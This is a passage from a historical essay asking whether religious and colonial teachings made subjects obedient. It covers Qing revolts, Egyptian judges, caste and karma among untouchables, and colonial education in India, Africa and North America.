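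### Crop failures, eclipses and revolt

Historians can rarely test whether such teaching kept people quiet. In *Can cultural norms reduce conflicts?* (2014), the economists Kung and Ma tried to do so for Qing China between about 1651 and 1910. Hungry peasants often rebelled, so Kung and Ma asked whether crop failures set off fewer rebellions in counties where Confucianism, which stressed subordination and peace, was stronger. They measured its strength by the number of Confucian temples and of "chaste women", such as widows whom the community honoured for refusing to remarry. Crop failures did set off rebellions, but the effect was smaller in the more Confucian counties. The difference was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show how many revolts Confucianism might have prevented.

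Peaceful counties may have found it easier to build temples and honour widows. To deal with this, Kung and Ma predicted how Confucian a county would later be from the number of sages it produced between 500 BCE and 550 CE, which Qing rebellions can't have affected. But a place that produced sages may also have had better land, older schools or richer clans, any of which could keep a county calm in a famine. A clan that handed out grain would have prevented revolts without changing anyone's beliefs. Material conditions clearly mattered, since Jia (2011), in *Weather Shocks, Sweet Potatoes and Peasant Revolts in Historical China*, found that droughts raised the number of peasant revolts by about 10 per cent between 1470 and 1900, and that the effect weakened as sweet potatoes spread.

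Eclipses are a cleaner test because they do not harm the harvest. Miao and colleagues matched 1,956 peasant rebellions between 1647 and 1911 to the narrow strips of land where a solar eclipse was total. Counties inside a strip were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to have a rebellion that year than other counties in the same province. That is a large effect for a rare event, and perhaps a reason for caution. In *Shaking Legitimacy*, Bai (2023) found that earthquakes strong enough to feel but too weak to do damage also led to more conflict.

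Eclipses had a larger effect on rebellion in counties with a Confucian temple, whereas Kung and Ma found that hungry peasants in such counties were less likely to revolt. Both results make sense if Confucian teaching discouraged rebellion in ordinary hard times but justified it when Heaven seemed to disapprove of the ruler. Another possible explanation for the eclipse result is that counties with temples had more scholars to record rebellions. But better records would also make these counties look more rebellious after crop failures, so they can't explain Kung and Ma's finding.

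The evidence from eclipses and tremors does not prove that the rebels believed in the mandate. A peasant who thought an eclipse was only a shadow might still join a revolt if he expected his neighbours to treat it as a signal. An earlier version of Bai's paper, *Shaking Legitimacy* (2021), found a much larger effect in regions with more ethnic and linguistic division, where people would find it harder to organise by other means. This supports the idea that the events served as a shared signal.

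### Egypt's judges and the Nile

No official in China had the job of announcing that Heaven had withdrawn its mandate. In medieval Egypt, the chief religious judge came closer to having such a role. The country depended on the yearly Nile flood, and a flood that was too low or too high meant hunger. In *Revolt on the Nile*, Chaney (2013) used centuries of flood records to show that in years of abnormal floods, rulers were less likely to replace the judge, who was the country's highest religious authority. The share of resources going to religious buildings also rose in those years.

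Chaney argues that hungry people were ready to revolt and the judge could have coordinated them, so the ruler had to keep him content. A ruler in a crisis might also hesitate to replace any senior official, but this would not explain the extra money for religious buildings. Chaney's evidence suggests that in bad years Hume's sultan of Egypt needed the judge's good opinion as well as his soldiers'.

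The people did not necessarily gain much from this. Their anger gave the judge his power, but the rewards that Chaney measures, a secure post and money for religious buildings, went to the religious establishment. Clergy who can withhold their approval can check a ruler, but they are the first to benefit. English bishops used this power in 1688 to stop a king who was, among other things, offering toleration to people outside their Church.

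### What ordinary subjects believed

Almost everything above comes from people who could write, and most of them had a stake in the doctrine. This affects even the statistics. Miao and colleagues stress that independent local scholars compiled the Chinese county chronicles and had little reason to hide revolts. But these scholars had spent years memorising books that taught that eclipses condemn rulers, so they may have recorded riots more carefully in eclipse years, or called them rebellions. Similarly, Rowe (2014), in *Violence in Ming-Qing China*, thinks that late imperial China was probably as violent as any society in history, and that this is easy to miss because Confucian values give such a different impression.

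The few surviving statements by rebels are mostly about material things. Followers of Li Zicheng, whose rebellion brought down the Ming in 1644, called for equal land and an end to taxes and debts. These slogans show what leaders thought would attract peasants. The same peasants may also have believed that Heaven sent the drought.

Court records get closer to ordinary speech. David Cressy's *Dangerous Talk* (2010) collects English cases of people who got into trouble for insulting their monarchs, often while drinking, so decades of sermons had not made everyone reverent. But each case reached a court because somebody reported it, and that person may have been loyal, frightened or settling a score. For China, *Praying for Rain* (2026) uses judicial archives and missionary records to reconstruct how officials, villagers and Christian missionaries competed over who could bring rain during Qing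 droughts. It treats the rites as both a political performance and a duty that villagers owed one another. A villager who joined a rain procession may have thought that the magistrate had angered Heaven, or may just have wanted rain and been afraid to stay at home.

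## Caste, and whether those at the bottom believed in it

James I taught that a tyrant was God's punishment for his subjects' sins. The Hindu doctrine of karma explains hardship in a similar way, but for each person individually. It holds that every act has moral consequences for whoever does it, in this life or a later one, so people born into a despised group earned their place through misdeeds in past lives they can't remember. They can rise only by doing the duties of their present rank and being reborn higher. Max Weber thought that as long as Hindus held this belief, "revolutionary ideas or progressivism were inconceivable". If he was right, caste is one of the purest cases of rule by belief in history. But anthropologists have argued since the 1950s about whether the people at the bottom believed any of it.

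### How the parts fitted together

The English word "caste" covers both varna and jati. The varnas are four ranked classes described in a hymn in the Rig Veda, one of the oldest Hindu scriptures. In the hymn, the gods cut up a primeval man, and the Brahmins (priests) come from his mouth, the Kshatriyas (warriors and kings) from his arms, the Vaishyas (commoners, later mostly traders) from his thighs and the Shudras (servants) from his feet. The jatis are the thousands of groups that people actually belong to. Most have a traditional occupation, and all expect their members to marry within the group.

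The four varnas are the same all over India, but the rank of a jati is local and often disputed. Jogdand, Khan and Mishra (2016), in *Understanding the Persistence of Caste*, point out that even some Brahmins are considered impure because they conduct funerals, and that in parts of north India the non-Brahmin Gujjars dominate the Brahmins.

The hymn does not mention untouchables, whom later Hindu thought placed below all four varnas on grounds of pollution. In this view, blood, death and bodily waste pollute, and the higher jatis stay pure by leaving work that involves these things to others. The people who do this work pass their impurity to their children, and to anyone who touches them or takes food or water from them. India's constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability. The legal term for the former untouchables is now Scheduled Castes, and many call themselves Dalits, "the oppressed".

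Raj (1987), in *The Social Bases of Obedience of the Untouchables in India*, explains what landowners gained from these rules. The law code of Manu barred Brahmins from ploughing, and landowners of other high castes also thought field work beneath them, so they needed labourers who could not leave. Untouchability provided them by keeping a large group of people from owning land or entering better trades, and marriage within the jati passed this position on to their children. Priests repeated the ranking at every wedding and festival by serving some families and refusing others.

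Villagers kept untouchables out of temples and schools and away from the common well, and made them live in a separate settlement. In many areas villagers also forbade them to wear shoes or gold or to carry an umbrella. These last rules are hard to explain as protection against pollution. They made untouchables look poor and humble, which suggests that the higher castes were protecting more than their purity.

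### The case for consensus

The French anthropologist Louis Dumont made the most ambitious argument that everyone in the caste system shared its values. In *Homo Hierarchicus* (1966), he derived caste from a single opposition between pure and impure. In his account, the Brahmin can be pure only because others take on impurity, so both belong to one whole, which Hindus value above any individual in it. He also separated status from power. A king commands the priest but ranks below him, so Dumont thought Westerners were wrong to see caste as an extreme form of class.

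Dumont had done fieldwork in south India, but his theory relies heavily on Sanskrit texts that Brahmins wrote, which are good evidence of what Brahmins wanted others to think.

Moffatt (1979), in *An Untouchable Community in South India*, looked for the same values among untouchables in Endavur, a village in Tamil Nadu where he did fieldwork in the early 1970s. The village's priests, barbers and washermen would not serve untouchables, who had responded by creating a caste order of their own. The largest untouchable caste had its own priests, who ranked above it as Brahmins do in the wider order, and its own washermen, who ranked below it. It also looked down on the leatherworkers. Untouchables performed the roles that the higher castes gave them in village ritual, such as drumming. Moffatt concluded that untouchables often questioned their own place in the system but seldom the system itself.

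This is better evidence than a text or a polite answer to a visitor, because nobody forced the untouchables of Endavur to rank one another. But it does not prove as much as Moffatt thought. *Replication and consensus* (Deliège, 1992) argues that copying an institution and agreeing with the values behind it are not necessarily connected. People whom the barber refuses still need someone to cut their hair, and a despised group may enjoy having someone to despise without thinking the ranking is just. *Paraiyar Drummers of Sri Lanka* (1983) describes the reverse case, in which untouchable drummers in two places in the east of the island seemed to share the assumptions of caste but had no such elaborate hierarchy among themselves. Political and economic conditions also limited what culture and organisation they could build.

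### What untouchables told people they trusted

The American anthropologist Gerald Berreman called Dumont's theory the Brahmin's view of caste. He had worked in a Himalayan village in the late 1950s, at first with a Brahmin interpreter. When the interpreter fell ill, a Muslim replaced him, and the low-caste villagers talked much more freely. They resented how the higher castes treated them and did not think they deserved it.

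Many early studies had the same problem and no such accident to correct it. Deliège (2002), in *Is There Still Untouchability in India?*, notes that the first village ethnographers met untouchables in the presence of higher castes. M. N. Srinivas, the best known of them, admitted that he had not known the untouchables in his village as well as he wanted to. Deliège also reports Moffatt's fair reply that the next generation of researchers had reasons to exaggerate how differently untouchables thought, because they sympathised with them and wanted to find something new.

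Raj did his fieldwork in Malligapuram, an untouchable settlement in the same district as Endavur. He was a Jesuit who had served there as a priest, and he asked people directly about rebirth and karma. Most older people did not know the doctrine. The younger ones had learned of it at school and rejected it. One man joked that his grandparents might at least have sent a postcard from their next life. Another said that if anybody deserved karmic punishment, it was the Brahmins. Raj attended six funerals, three Hindu and three Christian, and heard nobody mention the soul's journey. The Brahmins in the nearby town discussed karma in the temple every evening and considered their rank a reward.

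Some families in Malligapuram had been Catholic since about 1930, and people may tell a priest what they think he wants to hear about Hinduism. But the anthropologist Kathleen Gough, who was not a priest, heard much the same from another untouchable caste further south. When she asked some older men where the soul goes after death, they collapsed laughing and asked whether she had been there.

In the 1970s, the American scholar Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed untouchables in Punjab for *Religion as Social Vision* (1982). He also found that most did not accept the religious explanation of their place, and that they tended to blame an old injustice by the higher castes. Punjab is unusual, however. According to *Untouchability in rural Punjab* (2008), it has the largest proportion of Scheduled Castes of any Indian state, and its majority religion, Sikhism, rejects caste in principle. Untouchables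 elsewhere could also feel that they were outside Hinduism. Hindutva Watch's *When the Dalits were ‘untouchables’ and not counted among Hindus* describes how an ethnographer in Benares in 1971 was surprised to hear the sweepers she was studying speak of "the Hindus" as other people.

These studies damage Weber's claim about karma more than Dumont and Moffatt's claim about purity and rank. A person can laugh at rebirth and still think some people are unclean. Raj met a schoolteacher in Malligapuram who refused to eat in the houses of the Vanniyars, a higher-ranking farming caste, because they were dirty and smelled like corpses. Raj reads this as contempt for the caste order, but the teacher was also using its central idea, purity, against the people above him.

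Low castes told similar stories about their origins. In one from Malligapuram, the first Paraiyan was a Brahmin priest who had stolen meat meant for the god Shiva. The Valaiyars, a low caste that Deliège studied, said that when a god handed out sacred ashes, other castes came with pots or open hands, while their own ancestors brought a net. The tellers explained their low position by an ancestor's theft or foolishness, which left them blameless. But, roughly as Moffatt said, nobody in the stories asks why there should be high and low castes at all.

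### Who believed in karma?

The people most attached to karma seem to have been those whose privileges it justified, much as Abercrombie and his colleagues would have predicted. Jogdand and colleagues cite anthropologists who found that people rarely use karma to justify anyone's rank, and that those who do are mostly from the higher castes. They also cite a 1970 survey in which most university students disbelieved in karma and rebirth, with disbelief greater among the lower castes. The three writers are open about their sympathies. They say the real question is whether we want low castes to share the values that degrade them, but answering that would not show whether low castes do share them.

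The most detailed later survey, *Ideological Support for the Indian Caste System* (Cotterill, Sidanius and colleagues, 2014), also covered students. The researchers asked 385 of them at a university in Delhi, a third from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, how far they agreed with statements about karma, for example that their caste reflected their deeds in a past life. The average answer was 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, so students tended to disagree. Those who agreed more also tended to prefer unequal societies and to think it acceptable for higher castes to keep lower castes out of their neighbourhoods. The researchers argue that people who like hierarchy use karma to justify it, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the preference for hierarchy or the belief in karma came first.

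They did not report the answers by caste, which would be the most useful thing to know, and students at an English-speaking university do not represent villagers. The Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021), which surveyed about 30,000 adults, found that 77 per cent of Hindus, and the same share of Muslims, believed in karma, but only 40 per cent of Hindus believed in reincarnation. A large share of Hindus must therefore mean something by karma that doesn't involve past lives and so can't explain anyone's caste.

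### Land, wages and fire

Raj attributes untouchables' obedience to their dependence on landlords for their next meal. In Tamil Nadu, he reports, 63 per cent of working untouchables were landless labourers, compared with a third of all workers, and a man might earn three rupees a day, about thirty American cents at the time. Many were in debt to the landlord who employed them. He might also lend them money in a bad year or speak for them to an official, and a family that offended him lost the work, the loans and the help at once. The people of Malligapuram stood before their landlords with folded hands and bent knees, but cursed them in the evening outside the church.

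The law offered little help against landlords who used violence. Raj writes that newspapers reported 15,070 attacks and other abuses against untouchables in 1978. The police filed 7,704 cases, and the courts convicted in 490. He also describes a night in the late 1960s when landlords in the Thanjavur district burned down the huts of landless labourers and killed more than forty people. The Madras High Court acquitted the accused, partly because the judges found it hard to believe that rich men would have gone there themselves instead of sending servants. Labourers who heard of that judgment had reason to be careful whether or not they believed in a religious doctrine.

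Raj also recorded a fatalism that fear and hunger do not explain. People in Malligapuram said that misfortune was "head writing", a script that a god fixes for each person at birth. They spoke this way about a child's blindness and the famine of 1982, though younger people thought willpower could change the script. Nobody was thought to have earned their script, so this fatalism gave landlords no right to rule, but the resignation probably helped them anyway.

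We can weigh dependence against belief by looking at what happens when dependence weakens. In Alangkulam, a village in another part of Tamil Nadu, Deliège found in the early 1990s that hardly anyone made a living from land alone. The Pallars, officially a Scheduled Caste, shared wells and meals with the Valaiyars, who ranked about as low but were not on the official list. Some Pallars owned brickworks and employed Valaiyars. Deliège could find no clear case of discrimination over ritual pollution, though the two castes still voted against each other and some of their disputes turned violent. Rules that people had supposedly held sacred for centuries had faded within a few decades of their finding other work. However, the rules could fade more easily in Alangkulam because almost everyone there belonged to one of two low castes, and there were few high-caste landowners to insist on them.

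Where higher castes do insist on deference, violence may replace it. Jogdand and colleagues quote the Dalit writer Anand Teltumbde, who thinks attackers used to act out of contempt, confident that nobody would punish them, and now act in revenge for Dalits asserting themselves. Official figures for such crimes have risen steadily, though some of the increase must come from victims who would once have been too frightened to go to the police.

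### Up the ladder or off it

Low castes were never as passive as Weber's theory requires. Many tried to rise by adopting Brahmin customs such as vegetarianism and the sacred thread, which the top three varnas wear. Srinivas named this practice Sanskritisation. After British officials ranked castes in the 1901 census, hundreds of groups petitioned for a higher place. In 1911, the census office in Bengal received more than fifty kilograms of petitions.

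A caste that petitions census officials to be recorded as Kshatriya may accept the hierarchy and object only to its own place in it, like the slaves in Genovese's account who held a master to his promises. It may also reject the ranking altogether, since people make claims in terms the authorities will recognise, and the census had no column for that view. How a caste treats those below it is more revealing. One that claims a higher rank and then refuses water from leatherworkers has accepted more of the system than its petition alone would show.

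People have rejected caste itself for almost as long. The Buddha admitted untouchables to his monastic order. From the twelfth century, Hindu devotional movements taught that anyone could reach God through love, and one of their best-loved poets, Ravidas, was a leatherworker. But a village could accept this equality before God and still bar untouchables from its well. In the nineteenth century the reformer Jotirao Phule, himself from a low caste, went further. He described Brahmins as the descendants of foreign conquerors who had invented caste to exploit the people they defeated. Yet even he claimed that the lower castes had once been Kshatriyas.

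B. R. Ambedkar, an untouchable who studied in New York and London and later led the drafting of India's constitution, gave the fullest analysis. In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), a speech written for a Hindu reform society that cancelled the event after reading the text, he argued that each caste takes pride in standing above some other, so the castes never unite against the system. That would explain the ranking among the untouchables of Endavur without assuming that they thought caste was just. To explain why those at the bottom had never made a social revolution in India, he pointed first to force: "They could not bear arms, and without arms they could not rebel." He thought that because they also had no education, they came to accept servitude as their fate. He blamed religious belief for caste too, but mainly the belief of caste Hindus, who he thought would not give up caste until they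 stopped treating their scriptures as sacred.

Some untouchables rejected the caste hierarchy by leaving Hinduism. In Punjab, the Ad Dharm movement of the 1920s taught that untouchables were India's original people and had a religion of their own, and more than 400,000 people registered as members in the 1931 census. On 14 October 1956, Ambedkar became a Buddhist at Nagpur, and several hundred thousand of his followers converted with him. India's census counted about 180,000 Buddhists in 1951 and 3.25 million in 1961.

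Most of the converts came from Ambedkar's own caste, the Mahars, so some may have been following their neighbours or their leader. But they gained little by converting. According to Cultural Survival, an organisation that campaigns for indigenous peoples, conversion rarely improved how others treated them, and they often lost legal protection. People who gave up that protection to leave Hinduism had probably stopped believing some time earlier that they deserved their place in it.

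Ambedkar thought that marriage between castes would do more to end caste than shared meals or new laws. In the Pew survey, 64 per cent of Indians said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying into another caste, and few of the Hindus among them would need to appeal to karma to explain why.

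## Colonial civilizing missions

A person born untouchable could hope for a higher rank only in another life. The Europeans who governed colonies in the nineteenth century offered their subjects more hope. They claimed that colonial subjects were inferior only because they had not yet learned the habits that self-government required, and that Europeans would rule them until they had. The French called this the *mission civilisatrice*, or civilizing mission. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. In 1919 the victors of the First World War wrote the idea into the Covenant of the League of Nations, which placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations".

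James I claimed to be a father to his subjects, a relationship they could never outgrow. Colonial officials instead treated the colonized as pupils, who would one day be ready to govern themselves. But the officials decided when that day had come, and they would lose power once it did. They also had to convince voters in Britain and France, who were winning rights at home, that it was decent to govern other people without their consent, and they had to give the colonized a reason to cooperate.

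### Macaulay's class of interpreters

In 1813 Parliament told the East India Company, which ruled much of India, to spend a lakh (100,000) of rupees on literature, "learned natives" and the sciences. The committee in charge of the money later split evenly over whether to teach higher subjects in English or in Arabic and Sanskrit. Thomas Babington Macaulay, a politician and historian on the Governor-General's council, argued for English in the *Minute by the Hon'ble T. B. Macaulay* of 2 February 1835. He admitted that he knew neither Sanskrit nor Arabic, but claimed that no expert could deny that "a single shelf of a good European library" was worth all the literature of India and Arabia.

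Macaulay proposed to educate only part of the population, because the government could not afford to teach everyone. He wanted a class of "interpreters between us and the millions whom we govern", Indian by descent but "English in tastes, in opinions, in morals and in intellect". They would enrich the local languages with scientific terms and pass knowledge on to everyone else. Gramsci described a similar method in Italy, where the Moderates won over an educated minority and left the peasants alone.

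To show that Indians wanted to learn English, Macaulay pointed out that the government had to pay its 77 students of Arabic a total of more than 500 rupees a month, while students of English paid fees. The committee had 23,000 Arabic and Sanskrit volumes that it could not sell. Former students of the Sanskrit College had petitioned for government posts because they could not make a living after ten or twelve years of study. But this is better evidence that students wanted work than that they admired English literature, and in the terms of the villager and his lord, they were striking a bargain. Macaulay himself listed among the advantages of English that the ruling class spoke it.

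Macaulay also compared English in India to Greek and Latin in Renaissance Europe. Henry Prinsep, a senior official, objected that English was as foreign to most Indians as Arabic had been to medieval knights. The Governor-General, Lord William Bentinck, sided with Macaulay and directed the money to English education, though he kept the older colleges open.

Colonial officials also meant the law to teach. Macaulay expected the criminal code he was drafting for India to make the Hindu and Muslim legal texts useless to judges. James Fitzjames Stephen, who later held Macaulay's post on the council, described English law as a moral conquest that would outlast the military one. In 1883 the government proposed to let Indian judges in country districts try Europeans. Some of these judges had passed the same examinations in London as their British colleagues. White residents thought even an Indian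 who had become English in intellect, opinions and morals was unfit to judge an Englishman. They protested so fiercely that the government gave European defendants the right to a jury that was at least half European or American.

### The French in West Africa

The French Third Republic claimed to stand for the rights of man, which made an empire of subjects awkward to defend. *A Mission to Civilize* (Conklin, 2000) studies the governors general of French West Africa between 1895 and 1930 and concludes that they took the civilizing ideal seriously enough that it shaped their policy. They outlawed the slave trade within the colonies, built railways, set up secular schools that taught in French, and tried to weaken chiefs they regarded as feudal. After the First World War, having faced revolts against conscription and with an African elite asking for political rights, they turned back to the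 chiefs.

An official could believe in the mission and still use it to justify coercion. Administrators defended forced labour as a way of teaching Africans to work. Under the rules known as the *indigénat*, which France brought to West Africa from Algeria in 1887, a local administrator could jail an African subject for up to fifteen days without trial for offences such as failing to pay tax or showing disrespect. Men had to do days of unpaid work on the roads, and recruiters sent others to plantations and building sites. In French Equatorial Africa, at least 15,000 labourers died building the railway from the Congo to the Atlantic between 1921 and 1934.

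Africans could in theory become French citizens, who were exempt from forced labour and the *indigénat*. But applicants had to satisfy the authorities about their command of French, their work and their way of life. By the late 1930s, fewer than 3,000 of some 15 million people had citizenship, not counting the inhabitants of four old coastal towns in Senegal, who had special rights. France abolished both systems only in 1946.

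### Native American boarding schools

Officials in the United States could attempt a far more thorough conversion, because Native Americans numbered only about a quarter of a million in the 1890 census and the army had already defeated them. In 1879 Richard Henry Pratt, an army officer, opened the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania, hundreds of miles from most of its pupils' families. He summed up his aim in 1892 as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man". Staff cut the children's hair, dressed them in uniforms, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. Pupils spent about half the day at manual work, and many lived with white families in the summer.

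The government opened schools modelled on Carlisle across the country and did not rely on parents' consent to fill them. Congress authorised compulsory attendance in 1891 and two years later let officials withhold food rations from families who kept their children at home. In 1895 the army imprisoned nineteen Hopi men on Alcatraz, mostly for resisting the schools. The Department of the Interior found in 2024 that at least 973 children had died in the federal boarding schools.

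Many former pupils did not teach their children their native language. Pratt would have counted this as a success, but some of them explained that they wanted to spare their children the beatings they had suffered, which is different from thinking the language worthless. The schools also brought together children from nations that had seldom dealt with one another and gave them English as a common language. People who had studied or worked at such schools helped to found the Society of American Indians in 1911. Carlos Montezuma, a Yavapai doctor who had worked at Carlisle and admired Pratt, accepted that his people should assimilate. He then demanded that the government close the Bureau of Indian Affairs, arguing that people ready for citizenship did not need guardians.

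### Seeing oneself through the colonizer's eyes

In *Masks of Conquest* (1989), the literary scholar Gauri Viswanathan argued that British officials made English literature a subject of study in India before schools in England did, and for political reasons. The government had promised to stay neutral in religion, and officials feared revolt if they taught Christianity openly. Yet some of them thought that Western science alone would leave Indians sceptical and disobedient. English poems and essays solved the problem because students could absorb Christian ideas of duty and sin from them without anyone teaching scripture. Books also showed students the English at their best, whereas most Indians met them as tax officials and soldiers. Viswanathan deliberately studied British intentions and not Indian students' responses, so her evidence can explain the curriculum but doesn't show whether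 it worked.

The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o described his colonial schooling in *Decolonising the Mind* (1986). He spoke Gikuyu at home and at his first school. After the British declared a state of emergency in 1952, they took over the schools that Kenyan nationalists had run, and English became the language of teaching. Teachers caned children caught speaking Gikuyu or made them wear a plate with words such as "I am a donkey". Teachers also gave one pupil a button to pass to the next child he heard speaking Gikuyu, who passed it on in the same way. At the end of the day, each child who had held the button had to name whoever had given it to him, so the children learned to inform on one another. A pupil who did well in everything except English could not go on to secondary school.

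Ngũgĩ argued that colonizers used guns to subdue people physically and language to subdue their minds. He thought that a child who learns about the world from books that portray Africans as savages, or leave them out, starts to see himself and his parents as an outsider would. The punishments for speaking Gikuyu are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a child who avoids the language when a teacher is listening may only be avoiding the cane. Ngũgĩ's own career is stronger evidence. He studied English literature and published his first novels in English as James Ngugi, but later gave up both the name and the language. The government of independent Kenya jailed him without trial at the end of 1977, after he had helped write a play in Gikuyu.

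Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from the French Caribbean island of Martinique, wrote an influential account of this kind of self-contempt. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), he described schoolchildren who recited "our ancestors, the Gauls" and identified with the white explorer in their adventure stories. Islanders gained standing as their French improved, and they thought of Africans, but not themselves, as black. In France, Fanon found that white people saw both as black. He thought the sense of inferiority began with economic subordination, which people then internalized as a belief about themselves and their skin.

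Frantz Fanon took a quite different view in *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961), written after he had worked in Algeria and joined its war of independence. He argued that in Europe, teachers and moralists stand between the exploited and the people in power. In a colony, police officers and soldiers do, and they speak "the language of pure force". He thought colonial subjects were treated as inferior without being convinced that they were.

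The two books are about different people. France had held Martinique since 1635, and the islanders spoke French or a French-based creole and had been citizens for a century. Most Algerian Muslims in the 1950s were poor, had never been to a French school and lived under the authority of settlers who had taken the best land. Fanon found the colonizer's values in Algeria mainly among educated townspeople. His evidence came from patients, novels and his own life, so he could not say how common these feelings were, but it suggests that people absorbed the colonizer's view of them only after long, close contact with his culture.

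### How far the teaching reached

Few colonial subjects had that contact. The Indian census of 1911, taken about 75 years after Macaulay's Minute, recorded that about 6 per cent of people could read and write in any language, and less than 1 per cent in English. In the late 1930s, about 70,000 children were at school in French West Africa, which had a population of about 15 million. According to Dupraz (2017), adults in sub-Saharan Africa averaged only 1.2 years of schooling in 1950.

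Around 1900, roughly a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, administered almost 300 million people. Times Higher Education's *Cracks in the foundations of an historical enigma* (1999), a review of essays by the historian Rajnarayan Chandavarkar, asks how a "microscopic white minority" could rule so many. The British also had an army of some 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers, as well as the police and landlords' private retainers, so the small number of officials does not show that Indians accepted British rule. Chandavarkar describes a makeshift state that served many interests besides those of the British and sometimes broke into frightening violence. This fits Hume's remark about the sultan and his mamelukes, because the British had to keep the good opinion of the soldiers, clerks and landlords who worked with them and had pay, posts and land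 to lose.

In May 1857, Indian soldiers of the Bengal army mutinied against the British at Meerut, marched to Delhi and proclaimed the Mughal emperor their leader. Soldiers had heard that the cartridges for their new rifles were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. Many thought that the government meant to convert them to Christianity, despite its promises of religious neutrality. Landlords and peasants joined them across much of northern India, especially in Awadh, a kingdom the British had annexed the year before. The British took more than a year to put down the revolt, using reinforcements from overseas and mass executions.

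During the 1857 rebellion, English-educated Indians in Calcutta mostly stayed loyal to the British, as Macaulay would have hoped, but they were too few to influence anyone in Awadh. Schooling can't explain who stayed loyal, because the armies of Madras and Bombay, whose men had little English education, mostly did not rebel, and Sikh and Gurkha troops helped to retake Delhi.

After the rebellion of 1857, Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1858 disclaimed any wish to impose Christian beliefs on her Indian subjects. The government raised the proportion of British soldiers in the army in India to about one in three, kept most of the artillery in British hands, and relied more on princes and great landowners. These precautions suggest that the British did not think they had won their subjects' minds.

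### Dominance without hegemony

In *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997), the Indian historian Ranajit Guha applied Gramsci's ideas to colonial rule. He divided dominance into coercion and persuasion, and subordination into collaboration and resistance. Every relation of power has a dominant and a subordinate side, but the balance between coercion and persuasion, and between collaboration and resistance, depends on what people do in a particular time and place. Guha defined hegemony as dominance in which persuasion outweighs coercion, and argued that the reverse was true in colonial India. He found it a paradox that Britain, the leading democracy of the West, had set up an autocracy in the East.

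He thought historians had missed this because they wrote from the viewpoint of one elite or another. British writers wrote as if Indians had agreed to colonial rule, and nationalist writers wrote as if the Indian National Congress, the main party of the independence movement, spoke for the whole people. Both sides treated politics as a contest under British rules, like cricket. Officials would say that Gandhi was on a poor wicket, and Gandhi would accuse them of being un-British.

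*Struggles for Hegemony have not Ceased* (Chatterjee, 2022) explains that Guha saw British and Indian ideas combine in each part of the scheme. Coercion joined the British idea of order to *daṇḍa*, an older Indian idea of the right to punish. Magistrates and the police used coercion, as did caste councils, priests, heads of families and landlords with private forces. Persuasion joined the British idea of improvement to the Indian idea that the rich hold their wealth in trust for society. Obedience combined legal duty with *bhakti*, or devotion, and protesters could appeal both to the law and to religious ideas of justice. On this account, many Indians obeyed authorities that were much older than British rule, and the British only had to leave those authorities in place.

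Guha's contrast between India and Europe has drawn the sharpest attack. He wrote that the middle classes who triumphed in England in 1648 and France in 1789 could speak for their whole societies, while the Indian middle class never could. The sociologist Vivek Chibber, in a reply to Chatterjee that Petitjean (2014) introduced in *Subaltern Studies Revisited*, objects that European capitalists had no more interest in bringing the lower classes into politics than Indian ones did. Chatterjee had answered that Guha was writing only about historians of India. Guha's text supports Chibber here, since it uses the English and French revolutions as its standard. But if Chibber is right, Guha's error concerns Europe. Even if Britain's rulers also had little hold on the minds of their own workers, as Abercrombie and his colleagues argued, that would not make British rule in India any more persuasive.

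Others criticised how Guha and his colleagues described peasants. According to Chatterjee, the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak thought they had shown that peasants thought differently from the elite, but not that peasants had an independent consciousness. James Scott complained that they romanticised the rebel, since peasants seldom revolt openly but resist in small ways every day. Bhattacharya's *The Colonial State* (2016) accepts that the British dominated without hegemony but also considers how far they achieved hegemony.

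Guha also never says how to weigh persuasion against coercion, which further weakens his scheme. His category of collaboration, like Gramsci's "consent", covers both bargains and belief, from the soldier who enlisted for pay to the student who admired the English. For India as a whole, the literacy figures and the events of 1857 support him. He is less helpful on the small educated class, the people most likely to be persuaded.

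### What the schools produced

The best measurements of how colonial schools affected their pupils come from Benin, the former kingdom of Dahomey, which France conquered in 1894. *Education and Human Capital Externalities* (Wantchekon, Klašnja and Novta, 2015) traced the first two intakes at four schools that missionaries and officials opened inland between 1895 and 1922. The founders wanted translators, nurses, accountants and guards for an administration that did not yet exist there. They knew little about the area, so their choice of villages and pupils was partly chance. The study compared the pupils with unschooled people of the same age, both in the same village and in another village 7 to 20 kilometres away.

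| Per cent who | Pupils | Unschooled, same village | Unschooled, village without a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed | 14 | 78 | 84 |
| Spoke French | 96 | 9 | 1 |
| Had white friends | 46 | 8 | 4 |
| Joined a political party | 43 | 11 | 5 |

Schooling gave these pupils the jobs and connections that Macaulay had promised his interpreters. It also made them about four times as likely as their unschooled neighbours to join a political party. One of the first pupils, Donou Marc, became president of the local traditional court, and a colonial administrator described him as an anti-French provocateur.

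The founders may have picked brighter or richer children. Wantchekon and colleagues calculated that such children's odds of selection would have to have been about seven times higher to explain the gap in farming, but only about twice as high to explain the gap in living standards. Most of the information came from relatives and neighbours decades later, and a second witness agreed with the first about the subject's occupation only half the time. *What Schooling Did*, from Oxford's Centre for the Study of African Economies, notes that the results may also overstate the effect of schooling elsewhere, because literacy was so rare that the first people to have it were unusually valuable. Above all, the researchers counted party membership without recording what the members thought of France. The results show that attending a colonial school did not make people passive, but they do not show that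 it made them rebels.

Missions may have had a more lasting effect on belief. After the First World War, Britain and France divided the former German colony of Cameroon, and the British gave missions incentives to open schools. In *French and British Colonial Legacies in Education*, Dupraz compared people on either side of the old border. The British side's early lead in schooling soon faded as the French invested more, but the British side had a larger share of Christians in every generation he studied. Converts did not always accept colonial rule, however. John Chilembwe, a Baptist minister in what is now Malawi, led an armed uprising against the British in 1915.

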